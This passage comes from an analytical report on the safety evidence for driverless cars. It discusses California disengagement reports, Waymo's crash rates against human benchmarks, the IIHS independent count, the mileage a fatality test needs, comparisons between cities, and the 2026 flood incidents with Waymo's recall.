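Companies judged for themselves which takeovers to report. If a driver braked for a cyclist and a simulation later showed that the car would have braked anyway, some companies might report the event and others might leave it out, as The Robot Report explained. In 2020 Toyota reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles, or one every 2.4 miles, while Waymo reported one every 29,945 miles. Their cars surely differed in ability, but hardly by a factor of more than 12,000. Templeton suspected that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to report only true safety events, and that companies below that figure might not be.

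Cruise's last reports are the clearest warning against treating a low disengagement rate as proof of safety. In 2022 Cruise reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles and said eight of them were to prevent accidents that other drivers would have caused. In 2023 it reported none in about 2.6 million test miles, driven with and without safety drivers. That was the best record of any large company in the state, but Cruise lost its permits in October 2023.

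The written descriptions might have been more useful than the counts for judging whether new kinds of failure kept appearing, since a researcher could in principle use them to estimate the missing mass. But Ward found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023, because each company tended to reuse its own templates. One template attributed a car's drifting too near the edge of its lane to "object, lane detection or other issue", which could describe many different mistakes. Ward also cites a project that tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios and found that many lacked enough detail to reconstruct what had happened.

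Ward used software to group the 312 descriptions by topic and traced 1,926 disengagements to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. This pooled result may largely describe one company's test programme rather than the industry, because Apple alone accounted for nearly half of the 2023 disengagements. Apple's cars disengaged about once every 142 miles, and its programme was far less mature than Waymo's.

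Companies also choose difficult roads on purpose. Waymo (2019) said it sought places that would challenge its fleet. According to techyes, Cruise's chief technology officer, Kyle Vogt, argued in 2017 that a minute of testing in San Francisco was worth about as much as an hour in the suburbs. A company that tests in the city will have a higher disengagement rate than one that stays in the suburbs, even with identical software. It is not always obvious which roads are harder. A study of reports up to November 2018, also in Ward's survey, found that cars were less likely to disengage on city streets than on freeways.

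The biggest distortion in recent years is that the disengagement record leaves out miles driven in commercial service without a safety driver, which a company can start once it trusts its cars in an area. Driverless passenger service in California averaged under 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022 but exceeded two million a quarter in 2024, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for passenger service.

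A fleet's reported average can fall even if no car has become worse. Suppose a fleet splits its test miles equally between a familiar district, where it drives 40,000 miles between disengagements, and a new one, where it drives 8,000. Its reported average is about 13,300 miles. If the familiar district moves into commercial service, the reported average drops to 8,000. This kind of effect could partly explain Waymo's slow progress after 2022, but the slowdown could also be real, and the reports don't contain enough information to tell.

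The California Legislature's *AB 3061* (2024) would have required companies to report collisions and disengagements in commercial service as well as in testing, starting in July 2025, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### The companies' objections and the case for keeping the data

Crowe quotes Waymo as saying in February 2021 that the disengagement rate had "limited value" for judging its system or comparing it with others. Waymo's published rate was then the best it had ever reported, so the company was not merely excusing a bad year. It added that its tests covered different vehicles, software, environments and objectives, and that one year's rate could not predict real-world performance. The reversal a few months later supports that last claim.

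The companies still publicised favourable numbers. Waymo (2019) presented its halved rate as evidence that its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations. Cruise, which had also criticised the reports, announced in 2021 that it had gone more than 60,000 miles between disengagements in the second half of 2020 and had none in the final three months.

Defenders of the reports usually argue that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal (2020) called them a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, likewise saw them as a reminder of how little there was to measure success by. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 as the first step in a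 larger effort to define the crash problem of automated vehicles.

The DMV warned in 2024 that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or for reaching broad conclusions about what the technology could do. They still had some use in showing sharp changes within one company, such as Waymo's in 2021 or Nuro's in 2025. A change like that is a good reason to ask what happened, and outsiders would not have known to ask without the reports.

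Templeton proposed making the reports more informative by separating the takeovers that matter from the rest. A company would rerun each takeover in simulation and classify it, for example as a dangerous act that would have led to a collision, a breach of traffic law without contact, excessive caution that blocked traffic, or a driver's misplaced concern. He conceded that without audits nobody could be sure that all companies were classifying takeovers the same way, and he worried that any published score might discourage drivers from taking over when something seemed frightening.

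### What California has collected since April 2026

The California DMV changed what it counts under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. The reports differ by type of permit, according to a DMV memo.

| What companies report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
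| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, when a human has to take over |
| Immobilized cars | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Police notices of alleged traffic violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Police have been able to issue the notices since July 1, 2026. An officer can mark a notice as a priority, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours.

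Hard braking has a physical definition, so the company has much less to decide. As California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) described the proposal, braking counts if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half of gravitational acceleration, for at least half a second. The car must also slow by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The count will include braking that correctly responded to someone else's mistake, and it will omit hard braking on slower city streets.

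The DMV uses the definition of a system failure in SAE International's *J3016*, which is a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. This is narrower than the old rule. If a car with nothing broken misreads a junction and the safety driver takes over, the company apparently would not have to report a system failure. Such takeovers may have made up much of what companies reported under the old rule, and they are the closest thing in those reports to an unexpected error caught before it did harm.

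Commercial fleets must now report both their mileage and their immobilized cars, so the state can calculate a failure rate for driverless service, which the old rules never provided. But the first quarterly figures date from 2026, and the new categories do not match the old ones, so the old and new figures cannot form a single series.

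## Do driverless cars crash less than people, and is their rate still falling?

Federal crash reports cover commercial service, unlike California's disengagement reports. Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage, so anyone can calculate a crash rate for its robotaxis. That rate is well below the rate for human drivers on similar streets, but it is less clear whether it is still falling. Crashes are also an imprecise measure of rare failures, because other road users seem to cause most crashes.

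### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Carscoops reported them in September in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo compares its fleet's crash rate with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

| Outcome of the crash | Human benchmark over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
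|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the number of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. They include every crash in each category, whoever was at fault. Three serious crashes is a small number, but the gap between 3 and 58 is too large to be explained by luck. The true reduction is plausibly between 85% and 99%.

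Waymo calculates the benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, but *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) describes separate freeway benchmarks that Waymo's researchers have prepared for later use. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile, so a fleet that drives mainly in those districts gets a higher benchmark.

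The last step applies only to the injury figure. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate how often people crash.

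The data on Waymo's crashes come from its reports under the Standing General Order. The company excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which someone hit a legally parked Waymo, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

Crash rates can count either crashes or crashed vehicles, and it is easy to mix the two when comparing robotaxis with human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate corresponds to the second figure because its cars mostly collide with road users outside the fleet. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the 1.9 figure makes it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers,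 as it should.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The larger study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% lower (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types studied.

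### The Insurance Institute's independent count

Waymo adjusts the human crash figures upward to allow for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, which car insurers fund, instead counted only the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary person would have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, since a company and its contractor may both have to report the same crash, and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded events that were not on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a human was driving, as well as two with missing descriptions, leaving 736 crashes.

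Three researchers judged for each crash whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the crashes. As a check, they looked at whether the federal record mentioned police involvement, and found that it did for 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest.

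Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. These cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between 60% and 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

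The 68% figure is cautious in one respect, because it counts every crash marked "maybe" as reportable. If we count only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers marked as a clear "yes", the rate falls to 0.50 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate. The true figure depends on how many of the "maybe" crashes a person would have reported.

Some categories had too few crashes for a firm result. Three crashes involved cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In Waymo's much longer record through June 2026, nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with a benchmark of 65.

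### Objections to the comparisons

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks mileage-adjusted studies above raw crash counts as evidence, but warns that their results depend on how researchers build the benchmark and on where and in what conditions the cars drive. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, for example, is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference. Much of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's weighting toward dense districts, since the IIHS figures cover whole urban areas, including Oakland and other places around San Francisco where Waymo did not operate at the time.

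Weighting by location seems right in principle, because a car that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. At the lower IIHS rate, people would have had about 404 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 183, including those too minor to be reported to police. That is 55% fewer, even though the comparison is biased against Waymo.

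Empty cars are a better reason to distrust the injury figures. A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to get hurt, and 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved empty Waymos. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect among crashes above a severity threshold, using reports from all driverless operators between 2021 and 2024. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only robotaxis with people inside raised the driverless share to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is approximate because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

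Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag are down too, by 82%. This is a good answer, because empty seats reduce injuries but can't explain why there are fewer hard impacts. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury is arguably a real benefit, though robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes old cars and people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo says it aims to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A study of more than 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims to check the effect of older cars. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general and 86% lower than for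 people driving recent models. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. Newer cars therefore explain little of the advantage, but this comparison doesn't separate out careful drivers.

The companies also write the crash descriptions that outsiders rely on. Jang used a language model to sort crashes based on these descriptions, then checked the results against the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these, even though Jang had told it to ignore fault and go by the geometry of the collision. Some descriptions leave out injuries or airbag deployments that the company recorded elsewhere on the form.

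This weakens the IIHS result a little. On roughly the same crashes, Jang's rule counted 26.8% as reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If the number of reportable driverless Waymo crashes rose in the same proportion, Waymo's rate would be about 61% below the human one. Waymo's own headline figures depend less on the crash descriptions, because they mainly use coded fields for injuries and airbags. Both studies, however, take Waymo's mileage from the company.

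The comparison leaves out some failures. If a Waymo brakes without cause and two cars behind it hit each other, Waymo's method doesn't count the collision. It counts driving into a closed lane only if that ends in a crash.

Nobody can repeat the exercise for other companies without their mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early attempt that included Cruise, compared Waymo and Cruise cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the humans, but the results for driverless cars were less encouraging, and Cruise's driverless rate was higher than Waymo's. However, the study had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. The rates for its groups ran from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, far above any police-reported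 rate, so they must include many slight contacts.

### Has the crash rate kept falling?

The early years show some improvement. In the IIHS data, Waymo had 16 reportable driverless crashes in 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 47 in 40 million miles in 2024. The rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Injury crashes fell more sharply, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, but there were only 14 in the two years.

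For later periods, we can subtract each of Waymo's cumulative totals from the next. Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles through March 2026, with about 156 injury crashes. The previous release ran through December 2025, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at that point as 170.7 million miles. Waymo (2026) gave only percentages in its announcement of that release, so the first two rows below are estimates. They assume the benchmark rate was the same in December as in March, and the counts could be off by several crashes.

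| Period | Rider-only miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through December 2025 | 170.7 million | About 120 | 0.70 | About 49 | 0.29 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | About 36 | 0.72 | About 17 | 0.34 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.28 |

The injury crash rate was flat, then dropped by about a quarter in the spring of 2026. There were 27 injury crashes from April to June, compared with 36 expected at the earlier rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

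The human benchmark also dropped in that quarter. The miles Waymo added from April to June raised the benchmark total by only 161 injury crashes, or 3.2 per million miles, compared with 3.9 for all earlier miles. Either the cars were driving on safer streets or Waymo had revised its benchmark. Either way, the cars had about 83% fewer injury crashes than people would have had on those miles, close to the cumulative reduction of 82% in all three releases.

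Serious crashes provide only weak evidence that the rate is falling. All three apparently happened by December 2025, with none in the next 100 million miles, but there would be a one-in-four chance of that pattern even if the rate had never changed. Waymo also needs a police report before it puts a crash in this category, so some recent crashes may not be counted yet.

The result is similar over a longer span. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), the first of these studies, covered 7.14 million miles through October 2023. Its final version put injury crashes 80% below the human rate, according to Jang. Waymo's total mileage has since grown 38-fold, and the reduction has risen to 82%. In the reliability growth formula, this corresponds to a β of about 0.97, where 1 means no improvement. With a β of 0.7, the slow end of the range engineers typically see in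 industrial tests, the reduction would have reached about 93%.

This β is rough, since the early study had few injury crashes and Waymo has changed some of its methods. It also leaves out everything the company fixed before it removed the safety drivers. An example in Waymo's FAQ gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The rate since then would be 0.23, which suggests a faster improvement. But the example is there to explain statistical significance, and its count may not follow the same definitions as the later releases.

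Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while its technology developed and its operational design domain grew. Google's cars had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers in a 2017 study, Waymo's was 55% lower at 7 million miles, and Teoh and colleagues found it to be 68% lower. Holding the rate steady while moving onto harder streets would be an achievement. The cars could have improved even if the average stayed flat, but the average alone can't show whether they did.

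*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found only weak evidence of a downward trend in California. Incidents per million miles declined between December 2020 and November 2024, but random variation alone would produce a trend at least that strong more than a quarter of the time. The mileage came from the disengagement reports, and the commercial miles missing from them grew over the period, so the true rate may have fallen faster.

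### Why crashes tripled in Los Angeles

The rate of reported minor crashes has clearly fallen, but this can look like a growing problem when the number of crashes rises, as it did in Los Angeles. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in the county in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 through October 5. The figures come from a dashboard that Matthew Raifman and his colleagues built with government data. The rate fell from 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

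Waymo's 2023 rate in Los Angeles, 57 crashes per million miles, is a poor starting point because it is based on about eight crashes in only 140,000 driverless miles. Comparing 2024 with 2025 is more reliable. Waymo drove about 5 million driverless miles in the city in 2024 and, judging by its published totals, roughly 33 million in 2025. Crashes tripled while mileage rose more than sixfold, so the rate fell from about 14 to about 7 crashes per million miles.

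Part of that fall may come from the federal damage threshold of June 2025, if the dashboard relies on federal reports. Most of the crashes are minor. More than 80% of those in 2026 caused no injury, as KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026) also noted, and fewer than 1% involved a suspected serious injury. Across all of Waymo's cities, 41% of reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph.

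### The floor that other drivers set

In 82 of the 186 Los Angeles crashes, the robotaxi was standing still. In one, a truck ran into the back of a Waymo that was waiting for a green light, a crash that better software could have done little to prevent. In another, an emergency vehicle hit a Waymo that had moved aside for it.

Such crashes would keep the rate above zero even if the car never made a mistake. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 reportable driverless crashes. Eliminating only those ten would have lowered Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 1.08 per million miles, which is 73% below the rate for human drivers instead of 68%.

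Waymo's own breakdown by type of crash fits this explanation.

| Type of injury crash, through June 2026 | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
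| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the 183 remaining injury crashes, and the Waymo was probably in front in most of them. The IIHS study found only two reportable crashes in which a driverless Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. It found 13 in which another driver ran into the Waymo, a rate 40% below the human one, though that difference might be due to chance. About 15 of the 27 injury crashes that Waymo added between April and June 2026 were rear-end crashes.

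Jang found the same imbalance across all driverless operators. In a two-car rear-end crash, one car strikes the other, so among human drivers the two roles are equally common. Automated cars struck another car about once for every eight times they were struck. Jang's method assumes that a car gets hit from behind in proportion to how much it drives. If robotaxis get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang found no sign of this, since the automated cars had already stopped in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers.

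The floor set by other drivers' mistakes can fall, however. Many intersection crashes begin when another driver runs a light or turns across traffic, and Waymo has cut intersection crashes by 96%, presumably because its cars often avoid collisions that other drivers would have caused. Gentler braking might also prevent some rear-end crashes. But a fleet whose remaining crashes come mostly from other people's mistakes will have a nearly constant crash rate, and a β close to 1, whether or not its own rare failures are becoming less common.

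A trend in the crashes that Waymo itself causes would be far more informative, but ten such crashes in 50 million miles are too few to show one. Tracking it would also require someone to judge every new crash by hand, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading descriptions will become unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report monthly mileage by location and NHTSA to record who or what was driving just before impact.

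### How many miles does a fatality test need?

Rarer outcomes take more driving to measure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles with safety drivers as enough to detect fairly large differences in minor collisions, which are common. Detecting differences that large in deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles because deaths are so rare.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people. If people die at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. At the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is about 275 million miles. They had small test fleets in mind, and 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would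 need 12.5 years to cover it. Waymo now drives that far in less than a year and a half.

The number of miles needed depends on the human death rate. Chen and colleagues put the US rate between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.34, their figure for 2022, about 224 million miles would be enough.

A national death rate is also hard to compare with Waymo's record because it includes freeways and counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts its own cars in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's urban areas were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

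Each fatal crash lengthens the test, because the fleet then has to show that its rate is low in spite of it.

| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo had no fatal crashes through December 2024 but has had at least two since. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Waymo has had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a missing police report has kept a crash out of the count.

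Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles with two fatal crashes, just short of the 286 million miles it would need to show a lower fatal crash rate than local drivers. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed that mark during the summer of 2026 if no further fatal crash occurred. A third would delay that until about the end of the year. Waymo would need far more miles to show a rate below the national one. The company says it has not driven enough to test fatal crashes separately, and it does not publish a figure for them.

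So the direct evidence on deaths is promising but incomplete. The injury data support it indirectly, because a fleet with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes is unlikely to have more deaths than human drivers unless its rare failures are unusually lethal. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover current causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving, but not the new ways a driverless car might kill someone.

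The calculation also treats all 271 million miles as driven by one system, although Waymo changed its software, vehicles and territory many times. Fatal crashes are so rare, at two per 271 million miles, that a bad update would take a long time to show up in the average.

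## Do new cities and new weather bring new failures?

Crash figures for each city show no clear sign so far that Waymo's cars crash more often when they first start driving in a new city. Storms have caused more obvious trouble, and Waymo has responded mainly by taking its cars off the road.

### Crash rates city by city

IIHS found large differences between cities when it counted the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported. Through 2024, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers in Phoenix (76% less), Los Angeles (71% less) and San Francisco (35% less), but 4% more often in Austin. The Austin sample was small because Waymo had only begun limited operation there that year, so the higher rate could have reflected a real problem or chance.

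Waymo has since published figures for much more driving, including in Atlanta, where service began in 2025.

| City | Service opened | Rider-only miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes | Per million miles (95% range) | Human benchmark | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 million | 52 | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.74) | 1.95 | 71% fewer (62% to 78%) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2022 | 82.4 million | 55 | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.87) | 6.71 | 90% fewer (87% to 93%) |
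| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 million | 58 | 0.86 (0.66 to 1.12) | 2.49 | 65% fewer (55% to 74%) |
| Austin | 2024 | 21.1 million | 11 | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.93) | 3.25 | 84% fewer (71% to 92%) |
| Atlanta | 2025 | 8.6 million | 7 | 0.81 (0.33 to 1.67) | 6.44 | 87% fewer (74% to 95%) |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates and mileages. The ranges allow for chance in those counts, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

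Austin now has the lowest injury rate of the five cities, which makes a lasting problem there unlikely. This is consistent with the IIHS result, which also counted crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period. The five rates are close enough that the cities might not differ at all. If Waymo's cars had the same underlying rate everywhere, chance would produce differences this large nearly 20% of the time.

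The human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the percentage reductions depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's cars have almost the same injury rate in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, yet the reduction relative to human drivers is 87% in one city and 65% in the other. Differences in how people report crashes may explain some of the gap between cities' benchmarks. Waymo applies a national correction for unreported injury crashes and acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location.

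San Francisco has the largest crash reduction of the five cities in Waymo's figures, but IIHS found a much smaller reduction there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, probably because Waymo weights its benchmark toward dense districts and IIHS does not. Waymo's own crash rates are therefore a better guide than the percentage reductions to whether the system performs equally well in different cities.

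The rate of airbag crashes, which doesn't depend on whether anyone reports an injury, is also similar across cities. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.23 per million miles in Atlanta to 0.32 in San Francisco. The two newest cities have the lowest rates, though Atlanta's is based on only two crashes. All three crashes with serious injuries happened in the older cities, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, but Waymo also drove most of its miles in those cities.

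### Do newer cities start worse and then improve?

Waymo published the same figures one quarter earlier, so we can separate the miles driven from April to June 2026.

| Cities | Injury crashes per million miles, through March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles | 0.70 (140 crashes) | 0.59 (25 crashes) |
| Austin and Atlanta | 0.76 (16 crashes) | 0.23 (2 crashes) |

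The newer cities had a slightly higher rate than the older ones at first, then a much lower one. Austin had no injury crashes in its latest 5.3 million miles. We would expect this pattern if the cars started a little worse in a new city and then improved, but two crashes are weak evidence of a trend. Even if the rate in Austin and Atlanta had never changed, there would be about a 1 in 13 chance of a quarter with so few crashes.

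The published figures also make it hard to detect a high crash rate in a city's first weeks, because Waymo includes only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison. Atlanta first appeared in the June 2026 release, about a year after the service opened there, and by then its first weeks were combined with many months of later driving.

Waymo also opens cities in stages. In July 2026 it described plans to run cars without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees. In Dallas and Houston, it admitted riders from an interest list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. Engineers can find many local problems during these stages, and any they find while a specialist is in the car never enter the rider-only record. California's disengagement reports, which might have captured some of these problems, did not cover testing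 in Texas or Georgia.

### How averages can mislead

A fleet's overall crash rate can rise even when the rate falls in every city. Suppose a company's cars crash 1.0 times per million miles in an old city and 2.0 times in a new one, where they drive 10% of their miles. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0, or 1.1. A year later, the rates have fallen by a fifth in both cities, to 0.8 and 1.6, but the cars now drive half their miles in the new city. The overall rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.6, or 1.2.

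Judged by the pooled rate alone, the cars would seem to have become 9% worse, although they had become 20% better in both cities. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The same effect can make a company look better, because a fleet that moves into easier places will have a falling crash rate even if its software never improves.

Waymo's mix of cities shifted in the spring of 2026. Phoenix, which had the lowest injury rate at the time, supplied 37% of all miles through March but only 23% from April to June. If each city had kept its earlier rate, this shift would have raised the combined rate from 0.71 to 0.75 injury crashes per million miles. Instead, the combined rate fell to 0.53, a drop of 25%, or about 29% after allowing for the mix of cities. A drop that large could still happen by chance about one time in eight.

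The effect is small because Waymo's cities have similar rates. It would be larger if a new city were several times as dangerous as the current ones. Waymo's human benchmarks suggest that differences of that size exist between cities for human drivers.

The same problem can arise within a city as the service area grows. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco fell from 7.25 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in a single quarter. If the newly added miles alone caused that drop, their benchmark would have to be just over 4. As with the fleet-wide benchmark, the cause could be quieter streets or a revised calculation. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco may therefore fall partly because its cars are driving on easier streets.

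### The San Antonio flood and its recall

The flooding recall began with an incident in San Antonio, a city for which Waymo has published no crash rate. Electrek (2026) reported that on April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi there slowed but still drove into floodwater, which swept it into Salado Creek, and that nobody was hurt.

According to NHTSA's recall filing, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane it may be unable to cross. The designers had evidently anticipated water on the road, and the sensors detected it, but the car responded wrongly. According to The Next Web, the software had no rule requiring the car to stop when there was water ahead.

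This may have been because most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops for every puddle in a fast lane risks being hit from behind. It is hard to judge how deep the water is, and a cautious rule will make cars stop where they could safely have continued.

Human drivers also drive into floodwater, so one Waymo car ending up in a creek doesn't show that Waymo handles floods worse than people do. But any of the 3,791 recalled cars could have made the same mistake in the same conditions.

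Waymo's first remedy, the weather and map limits, did not change how a car would respond if it still encountered water. NHTSA accepted the limits only as an interim measure. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. According to Transport Topics, Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards and refining its operations during intense rain.

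Waymo does not appear to have filed an amended report as of early December 2026. It may have improved the software anyway, but there is no public evidence of a lasting fix. The recall for freeway construction zones went further, as NHTSA lists software updates that help the cars recognise these zones and slow down when they may be in one.

### The floods that followed

The interim remedy failed after a month. On May 20, 2026, a downpour flooded streets in Atlanta and part of a downtown highway, and an empty Waymo got stuck. At least one other Waymo ran into trouble in the same storm, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Waymo suspended its Atlanta service the next day while it worked on detecting flooded roads, according to Tolomia's *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026). It also paused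 service in Texas because of the forecast.

Atlanta may have been a repeat of San Antonio, but the recall covers only higher-speed roads. If the Atlanta cars were on slow city streets, the defect was wider than the one described in the filing. Either way, limits based on weather and maps did not keep every car out of the water.

On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and water from manholes on Oak Street covered two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record) reports that another Waymo broke down or got stuck at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, and that the company paused service at about 11 a.m. Several of the cars had caused traffic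 jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

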